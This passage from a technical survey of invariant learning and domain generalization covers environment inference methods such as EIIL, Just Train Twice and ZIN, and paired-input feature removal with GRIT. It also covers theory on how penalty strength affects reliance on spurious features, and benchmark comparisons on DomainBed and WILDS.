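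More environments can also do harm. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, study methods that make the feature distribution for each label the same in every environment. Each added environment imposes another constraint, which can rule out useful features that are stable in most environments but not all. The researchers prove that, if the constraints hold exactly, adding environments never increases the information about the label in the best representation. With a fixed training budget, test accuracy rose and then fell as they added environments. To address this, they train several sub-networks and match features only among the environments that each one handles. This departs from IRM's aim, because a feature that is stable in only some environments offers no protection in the worst case.

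### A computational barrier

Even with enough varied environments and data, finding the invariant feature may take too long. Zhou and colleagues base their hardness result on a problem in which the label depends on one hidden combination of a few inputs. They assume that no efficient algorithm can find this combination from a moderate number of examples. The assumption resembles well-known conjectures, such as the conjecture that it is hard to find a planted group of mutually connected points in a large random network, but they do not claim that it follows from them.

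They then add one spurious feature, equal to the label times a coefficient that differs between environments, plus noise. The hidden combination is now the invariant feature, and any efficient method that recovered it would also solve the original problem, contradicting the assumption. This argument needs only two environments, so the difficulty does not come from having too few environments.

The result is less about spurious correlations than the paper's title suggests. In this construction, the spurious feature is a single separate input whose covariance with the label visibly changes, so removing it is easy. The hard part is learning the hidden combination, which would be equally hard with one environment and no spurious feature. Still, if the assumption holds, the theorem shows that no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to succeed whenever the invariant feature is identifiable. Zhou and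 colleagues also list conditions that make the problem tractable, such as when spurious features' correlations with the label change but invariant features' correlations do not. They suggest that Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds roughly meet this condition.

### Inferring environments from mistakes

When nobody has recorded the environments, an algorithm can try to construct them. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, propose EIIL, which first trains a reference model, usually with ERM. It then holds this model fixed and divides the training examples into two environments to maximize the IRMv1 penalty. Finally, it trains a new model on these environments with IRM or group DRO.

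With the logistic loss, the inferred environments are the examples that the reference model classifies correctly and those that it gets wrong. The penalty measures how the loss changes when the model's outputs are scaled up. Scaling them up lowers the loss on every correctly classified example and raises it on every misclassified one, so separating the two groups gives the largest gradients.

On Colored MNIST, ERM relies on colour, so the inferred environments are close to one where colour always matches the label and one where it never does. They differ much more than the original environments, where colour matches the label 90% and 80% of the time. Shape still matches the label 75% of the time in both inferred environments. Creager and colleagues found that IRM did better with these environments than with the original ones. On Waterbirds, their method improved worst-group accuracy by 18%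 over ERM.

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) uses the same division more simply. The method trains a network with ERM for a limited time, collects the training examples it misclassifies, and trains a second network on data in which each of these examples appears $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ times. The first network's training has to stop early, because a network that fits all its training data misclassifies none of it.

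The result depends on $\lambda_{\text{up}}$, the number of times each misclassified image is repeated. If the first network classifies Colored MNIST by colour, it gets 15% of the images wrong. Repeating these about 5.7 times makes colour match the label half the time, so colour no longer predicts it and shape is the better guide. Repeating them 20 times makes colour match only 22% of the time, and the second network could learn to use colour in reverse.

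Averaged over Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy by 16.2 points over ERM and closed 75% of the gap to group DRO. Average accuracy fell by 4.2 points. The method needs no group labels for training, but Liu and colleagues found that it needs them on a validation set, which they used to choose $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ and the length of the first training run.

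### Why pooled data are not enough

Both methods assume that the first model relies on the spurious feature. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, show that pooled data cannot confirm this. Consider two accounts of how a version of Colored MNIST came about, each with two environments of equal size:

| | The same in both environments | Different between environments |
|---|---|---|
| Account A | Label matches shape 75% of the time | Colour matches label 80% and 90% of the time |
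| Account B | Label matches colour 85% of the time | Shape matches label 80% and 70% of the time |

Once the environments are mixed, the two accounts give identical data. Shape matches the label 75% of the time, colour matches it 85% of the time, and the two are independent given the label. Shape is the invariant feature in account A and colour is in account B, so any algorithm given only the pooled data must give the wrong answer in at least one case. Lin and colleagues prove the general result that, for any pooled distribution of the kind they consider, another process with different invariant features produces the same distribution.

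They tested this on images made according to each account. The table gives test accuracy in per cent when the unstable feature matches the label 10% of the time.

| Method | Environment labels | Account A, shape invariant | Account B, colour invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| EIIL | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |

EIIL slightly outperforms IRM in the first case and fails in the second. In both cases the reference model relies mainly on colour, the stronger cue, so the inferred environments make colour look unstable and the final model discards it. IRM succeeds in both because the environment labels distinguish the two cases.

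Just Train Twice can succeed on photographs without contradicting the theorem because it uses a validation set with group labels, which supply the missing information about which feature is spurious. EIIL instead assumes that the feature ERM prefers is the spurious one. This may often be true of backgrounds, but it is false whenever the most predictive feature is also the stable one.

### Time, place and other side information

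Lin and colleagues propose inferring environments from extra information recorded with each example, such as the time or place of a photograph. Their method, ZIN, learns a function that assigns examples to environments using only this information. It chooses the assignment for which a separate last layer for each environment improves most on a shared one, while training the representation to make this improvement small.

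Two conditions are provably sufficient for feature selection and, under mild further assumptions, necessary. First, the extra information used to divide the data into environments must not improve prediction of the label once the invariant features are known. Second, for every spurious feature, some division based on that information must produce environments in which the feature's relation to the label differs. The first condition rules out letting the assignment to environments depend freely on each example's label, as EIIL does, because such a division can make even an invariant feature look unstable.

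In a simulation where a correlation weakened halfway through the period, ZIN received only the time of each example. Its worst test accuracy was 85.4%, compared with 85.5% for IRM with the true environments, 57.3% for ERM and 16.8% for EIIL.

On CelebA, the task was to recognise smiling, which the researchers had made correlate with gender. ZIN received annotations other than gender, such as whether the person was young or wore glasses. With one annotation, its worst-case accuracy was 47.6%, the same as ERM's. This rose to 63.5% with four annotations and 67.3% with seven. IRM reached 75.0% using environments based on gender.

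The first condition also matters in practice. When models trained on satellite data from elsewhere had to identify land cover in Africa, ZIN reached 66.1% with location as the extra information and 62.5% with climate, which violates the condition because it helps predict vegetation directly. EIIL reached 64.8% without extra information, so its assumption seems to have held there.

### Pairs that differ only in what should not matter

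A more direct source of information is a pair of inputs that differ only in a feature the model should ignore, such as the same bird on two backgrounds. Bai, Currie and colleagues (2025), in *GRIT*, use such pairs in a method that resembles subspace recovery, except that it compares individual inputs instead of the averages of whole environments:

1. Compute the features of both inputs with a fixed pretrained network and subtract one set from the other.
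2. Find the $r$ directions in which these differences are largest over all pairs.
3. Remove those directions from the features of the labelled training data.
4. Train a last layer on what remains, with ERM or any other objective.

If the pairs are exact and the features linear, each pair can expose one new spurious direction, so there must be at least as many pairs as spurious dimensions. In the colour-and-border example, one pair that differs only in colour and another that differs only in the border expose both cues, whereas the two mirror-image environments do not expose both for IRM. The pairs need no class labels, but someone has to know what the model should ignore.

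Real pairs also differ in accidental ways. Bai and colleagues prove that the error from this noise shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs and grows with the ratio of the noise to the weakest spurious direction in the collection. Many pairs that repeat one kind of change are therefore a poor substitute for pairs that vary in different ways, just as with environments. If $r$ is too small, some spurious direction remains, and the error of a model that uses it can grow without limit. If $r$ is too large, the method may discard useful features.

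They tested GRIT with 256 pairs on Colored MNIST and 240 on Waterbirds. They trained only a final layer on features from CLIP, a network pretrained on images and captions. The table gives test accuracy for Colored MNIST and worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds, both as percentages.

| Objective | Colored MNIST, alone | Colored MNIST, with GRIT | Waterbirds, alone | Waterbirds, with GRIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
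| ERM | 17.0 | 67.9 | 52.7 | 70.1 |
| IRMv1 | 59.9 | 70.3 | 47.8 | 78.8 |
| V-REx | 54.8 | 68.2 | 48.3 | 81.0 |
| Fishr | 65.3 | 68.9 | 47.2 | 80.8 |
| Group DRO | 30.9 | 68.0 | 79.8 | 81.9 |

On Colored MNIST, the pairs almost eliminate the differences between objectives, which suggests that the information in the pairs matters more than the penalty used with it. On Waterbirds, the choice of objective still makes a difference of up to 12 points. In 15 of 16 comparisons, GRIT also did better than a penalty on the difference between the predictions for the two inputs in a pair. That penalty acts on every direction in which the pairs differ, including those that come from noise.

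These pairs were easy to obtain because the researchers could recolour the digits and paste the birds onto new backgrounds. They used group labels or held-out colour environments to choose the settings, so the pairs did not replace labelled validation data.

The choice of pairs matters a lot on UrbanCars, where both backgrounds and objects are misleading. Worst-group accuracy was 20.4% with ERM. GRIT raised it to 56.7% with 256 pairs that differed in background, to 43.8% with 256 pairs that differed in the object, and to 71.9% with 128 of each.

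## Comparing the methods on the same data

Results from separate papers are hard to compare because each paper uses its own networks, environments and method of choosing hyperparameters. Several studies have run many objectives on the same data. The objectives perform very differently from one another when researchers plant a spurious feature and reverse its correlation with the label at test time, but they mostly perform about as well as ERM on collections of real photographs.

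### Predicting the effect of a stronger penalty

*From Objectives to What Models Learn* (Wang and colleagues, August 2026) derives from an objective's formula how a model's use of a spurious feature changes as the penalty grows. The method is based on the physicist Lev Landau's description of how magnetization appears near a critical point, which expands the energy in powers of the magnetization and keeps only the lowest ones. Here, the expansion uses powers of the weight on the spurious feature. If a method works, that weight ends up small, so the lowest powers determine what happens to it.

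The simplest case has one feature $X$ and the prediction $\beta X$ with $\beta=w\theta$, where $w$ scales the feature in the representation and $\theta$ is the last layer's weight on it. With half the squared error as the loss, the risk in environment $e$ is

$$R^e=L_e-c_e\beta+\tfrac12 q_e\beta^2.$$

Here $L_e$ is the risk of always predicting zero, $c_e$ is the mean product of feature and label, and $q_e$ is the mean square of the feature. Training also includes an ordinary penalty on large weights, $\tfrac{\mu}{2}(w^2+\theta^2)$.

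Suppose an invariance penalty adds either $\tfrac12\lambda_2\gamma w^2$, which is quadratic in the weights, or $\tfrac12\lambda_4\gamma w^2\theta^2$, which is quartic. The constant $\gamma$ measures how much the feature's behaviour varies between environments. If $\bar c$ and $\bar q$ are the averages of $c_e$ and $q_e$, the trained model has

$$|\beta|=\frac{\max\!\big(0,\ |\bar c|-\sqrt{\mu(\mu+\lambda_2\gamma)}\big)}{\bar q+\lambda_4\gamma}.$$

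A quadratic penalty lowers the numerator of the feature's weight, so the weight reaches zero at a finite penalty strength. A quartic penalty only raises the denominator, so the weight shrinks but never reaches zero. With $\bar c=0.5$, $\bar q=2.25$, $\gamma=1$ and $\mu=0.2$, a quadratic penalty removes the feature at $\lambda_2=1.05$, while a quartic penalty with $\lambda_4=100$ still leaves 2% of the original weight.

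If $L_e$ and $q_e$ are the same in every environment, the variance of the risks is $\mathrm{Var}(c_e)\,w^2\theta^2$, so the V-REx penalty is quartic. Fishr's penalty also starts with a quartic term, so both methods should gradually reduce the use of a spurious feature. IGA's penalty starts with a quadratic term, so it should remove the feature at a finite penalty strength.

IRMv1 starts with a quartic term too, but its higher powers matter more. Take colour in Colored MNIST as the only feature, coded as $\pm1$, so that $c_e$ is 0.8 in one environment and 0.6 in the other. Averaged over the environments, the V-REx penalty is $0.01\beta^2$ and the IRMv1 penalty is

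$$0.5\beta^2-1.4\beta^3+\beta^4.$$

The table gives the weight on colour that minimizes the average risk plus $\lambda$ times each penalty, leaving out the ordinary weight penalty.

| $\lambda$ | V-REx | IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| 40 | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.007 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.0007 |

The IRMv1 penalty is low when the weight is near zero or near 0.69, and higher in between. The best weight therefore hardly moves until $\lambda$ reaches about 50, then drops abruptly. If the ordinary weight penalty initially holds the weight at 0.5, a stronger IRMv1 penalty first pushes it the wrong way, up towards 0.69.

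Group DRO has no such penalty to strengthen. It emphasizes the environment with the higher risk, where colour matches the label 80% of the time, and this lowers the weight on colour from 0.70 to 0.60. The weight then stays at 0.60 because colour still predicts the label in that environment.

The prediction for V-REx fails when $L_e$ varies, because the variance of the risks then contains the term $-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(L_e,c_e)\,\beta$. This term rewards using the feature if environments with a high $L_e$ also have a high $c_e$. In the regression problem with uneven noise, it favours the effect over the cause.

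### From one feature to handwritten digits

Wang and colleagues first checked the formulas on single-feature models, and the predicted weights were accurate. They then trained the same type of model, which they call bilinear, on data from four environments with stable, spurious and noise features. Reliance on the spurious feature fell gradually with V-REx and Fishr, changed non-monotonically with IRMv1 and levelled off with group DRO. Non-linear (ReLU) networks with one to three hidden layers showed the same general patterns, but at different penalty strengths.

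The penalties can also suppress the stable feature. This happened at lower penalty strengths with 256 examples per environment than with 8,192, because chance differences between small samples can make a stable feature look unstable. For a penalty on differences between average features at $\lambda=100$, sampling noise with 256 examples added about 2.9 to the pressure against the stable feature, while the ordinary weight penalty added 0.2. With 8,192 examples, the noise added only 0.05.

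The last test used MNIST digits with a bright patch in one corner. The task and label noise were the same as in Colored MNIST. The patch matched the label in 83% to 87% of the images in the four training environments and in 15% of the test images. Wang and colleagues measured reliance on the patch directly, by recording how much the output differed between the same image with and without it.

The table gives this response relative to ERM's. Each score is the probability that the model ranks a random image of one class above a random image of the other, so guessing scores 0.5. The digit score uses the correct labels and averages over the patch. The test score uses the flipped labels, which limit a perfect digit classifier to 0.75.

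| Digits in the environments | Method | Response to patch | Digit score | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same images in each | ERM | 1 | 0.98 | 0.22 |
| | V-REx, $\lambda=3\times10^4$ | 0.006 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| | Fishr, $\lambda=3\times10^7$ | 0.008 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| Different images | ERM | 1 | 0.98 | 0.22 |
| | V-REx, $\lambda=10^3$ | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.55 |
| | Fishr, $\lambda=10^6$ | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.55 |

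When every environment contained the same digits with the same flipped labels, only the patch varied, and both methods almost completely removed the response to it. IRMv1 lost information about the digits at an earlier stage. When each environment had its own digits, matched for similarity, V-REx and Fishr did much worse. A stronger Fishr penalty cut the response to the patch to 0.01, but the digit score fell to 0.91 and the test score did not improve. Group DRO kept a substantial response to the patch throughout. Environments with their own digits had only a quarter as many images, so the worse results may come from the smaller sample as well as from accidental differences between the digits.

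The second setting is closer to real data, where no two hospitals or cameras record the same cases, but it is also where the methods are hardest to use. The best strengths in the table span more than four orders of magnitude, and the researchers identified them from complete curves that included the reversed test data. The theory predicts the shape of such a curve but doesn't cover how a network learns its features or how to choose $\lambda$. It also treats features one at a time. In an experiment where two features varied between environments but their combination was stable, none of the standard methods consistently kept the combination while removing a separate spurious feature.

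### Three sources of spurious correlation in text

The November 2026 text study by Grunenwald and colleagues tests whether it matters how a spurious correlation arises. They used three mechanisms:

- **Label-generated feature:** the label determines a planted word, as it determines colour in Colored MNIST.
- **Confounding:** a hidden variable influences both the label and the planted word.
- **Selection bias:** the training data over-represent texts in which an existing feature agrees with the label.

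The table gives accuracy in per cent after the correlation reverses, with ERM first and IRMv1 second.

| Mechanism | Book reviews | News articles | Film descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated feature | 12 → 67 | 42 → 80 | 15 → 73 |
| Confounding | 50 → 64 | 24 → 70 | 62 → 69 |
| Selection bias | 54 → 72 | 76 → 84 | 21 → 70 |

IRMv1 helps under every mechanism. How much it helps depends mainly on how badly ERM fails, which varies as much between datasets as between mechanisms. Flipping more of the training labels made ERM rely more on the spurious feature but changed IRMv1 little.

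The biographies, where the correlation between gender and profession occurs naturally, show a similar pattern. IRMv1 raised accuracy from 28% to 72% for the five pairs of professions with the most similar descriptions, and from 58% to 85% for the five least similar pairs. A model is more likely to rely on gender when the rest of the text distinguishes the professions poorly. Even with IRMv1, the model was wrong more than half the time on attorneys and paralegals, where accuracy rose from 8% to 47%.

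The study compares IRMv1 only with ERM, so it cannot rank the alternatives. Grunenwald and colleagues also cite Dranker and colleagues (2021), who found that IRM helped little on MultiNLI when the environments were the dataset's natural genres, but did better when they built environments that differed in a known bias. Most benchmarks use natural environments.

### DomainBed and the choice of settings

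Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built the DomainBed test suite in 2020 to compare methods under identical conditions. Its first version had seven image datasets and nine methods, including ERM, IRM and group DRO with environments as groups. DomainBed hides each environment in turn and trains on the others. Every method gets 20 random hyperparameter settings per hidden environment, and a fixed rule selects one of the resulting models. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran everything three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in all.

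They compared three selection rules:

- **Training validation** picks the model with the highest accuracy on held-out examples from the training environments.
- **Leave-one-out validation** trains with one training environment missing, tests on that environment and averages over all such choices. It then retrains the best settings on all the training environments.
- **Oracle selection** uses held-out examples from the test environment, but only to compare the 20 final models. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not regard this as a valid way to benchmark, because nobody has such examples for a truly new environment.

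The rule for choosing among runs can matter more than the training objective. On the usual Colored MNIST split, colour predicts the label more accurately than shape in the training data. If one of the 20 runs learns to use shape, training validation will therefore reject it in favour of a run that learned to use colour. With two training environments, leave-one-out validation trains each trial run on only one, so IRM and V-REx have nothing to compare.

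Under training validation, ERM scored 52.0% on Colored MNIST and IRM scored 51.8%. V-REx scored 52.1% when its developers later ran it under the same rule. Each score is an average over three hidden environments with very different results, which the table lists in per cent.

| Colour matches label, hidden environment | Colour matches label, training environments | ERM | IRM | ERM, oracle | IRM, oracle |
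|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 80 and 10 | 72.7 | 72.0 | 72.3 | 72.7 |
| 80 | 90 and 10 | 73.2 | 73.2 | 73.1 | 72.8 |
| 10 | 90 and 80 | 10.0 | 10.1 | 30.0 | 65.2 |

In the first two rows, one training environment reverses the correlation. Colour matches the label in 45% or 50% of the pooled data and is nearly useless, so even ERM learns shape. Only the last row tests the problem IRM was designed for. In that row, ERM and IRM both rely entirely on colour under training validation, but with oracle selection IRM is 35 points ahead. Group DRO reaches 37.4% in that case.

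The methods therefore tie at 52% because of how runs were selected. Some of the IRM runs did learn shape, but the selection rule did not favour them. Selection also explains why the V-REx score reported earlier was higher, at almost 69%, since its settings were tuned on the test environment. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) varied the environments instead. Adding another environment in which colour predicted the label in the usual direction left a large gap between the worst environment and the typical one, while adding a second reversed environment nearly closed it.

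With training validation, the methods had the following accuracies, in per cent, on the other datasets. CORAL, the feature-matching method, had the highest average. V-REx's developers ran it on only some of the datasets.

| Dataset | ERM | IRM | Group DRO | V-REx | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 97.9 | 98.1 | – | 98.1 |
| VLCS | 77.4 | 78.1 | 77.2 | 77.9 | 77.7 |
| PACS | 85.7 | 84.4 | 84.1 | 85.8 | 86.0 |
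| Office-Home | 67.5 | 66.6 | 66.9 | 66.7 | 68.6 |
| Terra Incognita | 47.2 | 47.9 | 47.0 | – | 46.4 |
| DomainNet | 41.2 | 35.7 | 33.7 | – | 41.8 |
| Average, with Colored MNIST | 67.0 | 66.0 | 65.5 | – | 67.2 |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no method beats ERM by a significant margin. ERM outperformed the best published results on four of these datasets, probably because of a larger network, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning. They add that the same techniques might also improve competing methods. IRM's average is one point below ERM's, mostly because of DomainNet. On the other six datasets, the two averages are within 0.2 points of each other.

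Model selection does not explain why the methods tie on photographs and drawings. On the five datasets from VLCS to DomainNet, oracle selection gives an average of 65.3% for ERM, 63.9% for group DRO and 63.2% for IRM. Even when settings were chosen using the test environment, IRM did not beat ERM on average. On Colored MNIST, by contrast, good settings existed but were hard to identify.

ERM and IRM still score about the same in recent work. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) froze the pretrained network so that only the objective differed between methods. Both methods scored 62.2% on PACS. ERM scored 74.3% on VLCS and 56.5% on Office-Home, and IRM scored 74.5% and 56.1%. The paper's own method scored two to four points higher on each dataset, so higher scores were possible.

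One possible reason for the ties on DomainBed is the small number of environments. PACS, VLCS and Office-Home have four each, which leaves three for training. In *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, Wang, Wu and Zhang prove a hardness result for the number of environments needed for low error in a new one, and they attribute the ties to this shortage. Zhou and colleagues point to the type of shift. In Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds, the spurious signal is simple and changes strongly, while the shifts in DomainBed's photographs can be subtle and involve many features at once.

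### WILDS and large pretrained networks

Koh and colleagues introduced the WILDS benchmark in 2021. It addresses the objection that classifying cartoons after training on photographs is not a realistic task. Its ten datasets have shifts that occur in practice, such as satellite images from different regions and tissue samples from different hospitals. Its developers also tested IRM and several other methods and, according to Grunenwald and colleagues, found no consistent advantage over ordinary training. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) also describes large gaps on WILDS, even for methods that excel on synthetic tasks.

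Results vary more across individual datasets than that summary suggests. Fish's gain on tumour detection and its loss on wildlife photographs, described earlier, both come from WILDS. On CivilComments, also part of WILDS, group DRO and balanced sampling clearly beat ERM, but they use labels for the relevant attributes. The methods fail most consistently to beat ERM when the test environment is new and they have only environment labels.

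Larger pretrained networks have raised scores far more than changing the objective has. On Terra Incognita, ERM scored 47.2% in the original DomainBed comparison. An undated leaderboard, HyperAI's *Domain Generalization On Terraincognita*, lists 61.9% for a method built on CLIP, 65.0% for one built on the large image network RegNetY-16GF, and 69.6% for a combination that includes CORAL and the newer network ConvNeXt-B. These entries differ in both network and training method, so they can't be used to rank the objectives, and newer systems may score higher. In the GRIT experiments on CLIP features, IRMv1, V-REx and Fishr, each used alone, all did worse than ERM on Waterbirds, so a strong pretrained network does not make these penalties reliable.

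A high score from such a network is also harder to interpret. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, warn that web training data cover so many styles that they may include the supposedly unseen test environment, such as sketches. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) raises a similar concern about standard pretrained weights. It recommends using self-supervised weights, which are learned without human labels, and evaluating each model on several test environments.

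### When a benchmark rewards the spurious feature

A more basic objection to the DomainBed and WILDS comparisons is that their test environments may not contain the kind of shift that makes a spurious feature harmful. On many benchmarks, models with higher accuracy on data like the training data also have higher accuracy in the new environment, a pattern called *accuracy on the line*. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that this pattern reveals this flaw in the benchmarks. Others take it as a sign that spurious correlations rarely matter in practice.

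Colored MNIST can illustrate the argument. Take the earlier rule that follows colour a fraction $p$ of the time and shape otherwise. Its training accuracy is $75+10p$ per cent. If colour matches the label $m$ per cent of the time at test, its accuracy there is

$$75+(m-75)\,p.$$

| Colour matches label at test | Accuracy of the shape rule | Accuracy of the colour rule | Effect of relying more on colour |
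|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 75% | 85% | Both accuracies rise |
| 78% | 75% | 78% | Both accuracies rise |
| 75% | 75% | 75% | Test accuracy is unchanged |
| 10% | 75% | 10% | Test accuracy falls as training accuracy rises |

The shift in the second row is real and lowers the colour rule's accuracy by seven points from training to test, but the colour rule still beats the shape rule. On such a benchmark, ERM would therefore score higher than a method that had removed colour perfectly. The invariant predictor scores higher only if the correlation weakens until colour is less reliable than shape.

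Salaudeen and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose reliance on spurious features and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. They audited leading datasets and found that most display accuracy on the line. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), the audit covered image datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, as well as the comments in CivilComments.

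Chest X-rays provide an example of the shift that such benchmarks miss. In one collection, many images of collapsed lungs also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube scores well on similar data but may miss untreated patients. If tubes are just as common in the test hospital's images, the model's accuracy there will not reveal the problem.

The same pattern can also hide failures within a test set. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues used an algorithm to search for subsets of test examples on which accuracy on the line breaks down. They found coherent subsets, sometimes more than half of the test set, on which models that were more accurate on familiar data were less accurate. Such a search is likely to find some subsets by chance, so the finding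 depends on whether the examples in each subset share a recognizable property.

DomainBed is still relevant despite this objection. If future data will resemble its test environments, the most accurate model is the right choice, even if it uses the background. "Misspecified" here means unsuitable for measuring robustness to spurious correlations, which people often use these scores to measure. Tests built around a known spurious feature don't settle the ranking either. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best methods on one such benchmark often perform poorly on another, and that some of the benchmarks are not meaningful measures. *OoD Bench* (2022) divides shifts into two kinds and finds that methods that are strong on one kind have limitations on the other.

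### Interpreting a tie with ERM

A tie on DomainBed is good evidence that IRM, V-REx and group DRO over environments are unlikely to improve average accuracy for someone who has a few natural environments, no labels for the spurious attribute and no test data. The finding has held across several datasets and network types, and on DomainNet, IRM and group DRO each lowered accuracy by at least five points.

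A tie with ERM in average accuracy is weak evidence that an objective does not change a model's use of spurious features. On Colored MNIST, IRM and ERM tied because the selection rule favoured models that used colour. On a test set where colour matches the label 78% of the time, a method could tie with ERM by losing some accuracy from colour and gaining some elsewhere, or by not changing the model at all. Average accuracy cannot distinguish these cases. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022) make a related complaint in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, that standard evaluations do not show which factors cause a method's poor performance. They propose splitting the error into separate components.

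When researchers can edit the suspected feature, they can check more directly whether a model relies on it. Wang and colleagues' patch test compares a model's outputs on two versions of the same image, so it can detect reliance on the patch even when that reliance would not hurt performance in the test environment. The same procedure would work for bird photographs with replaced backgrounds or X-rays with the tube removed. However, someone has to identify the feature first, which IRM was meant to make unnecessary.
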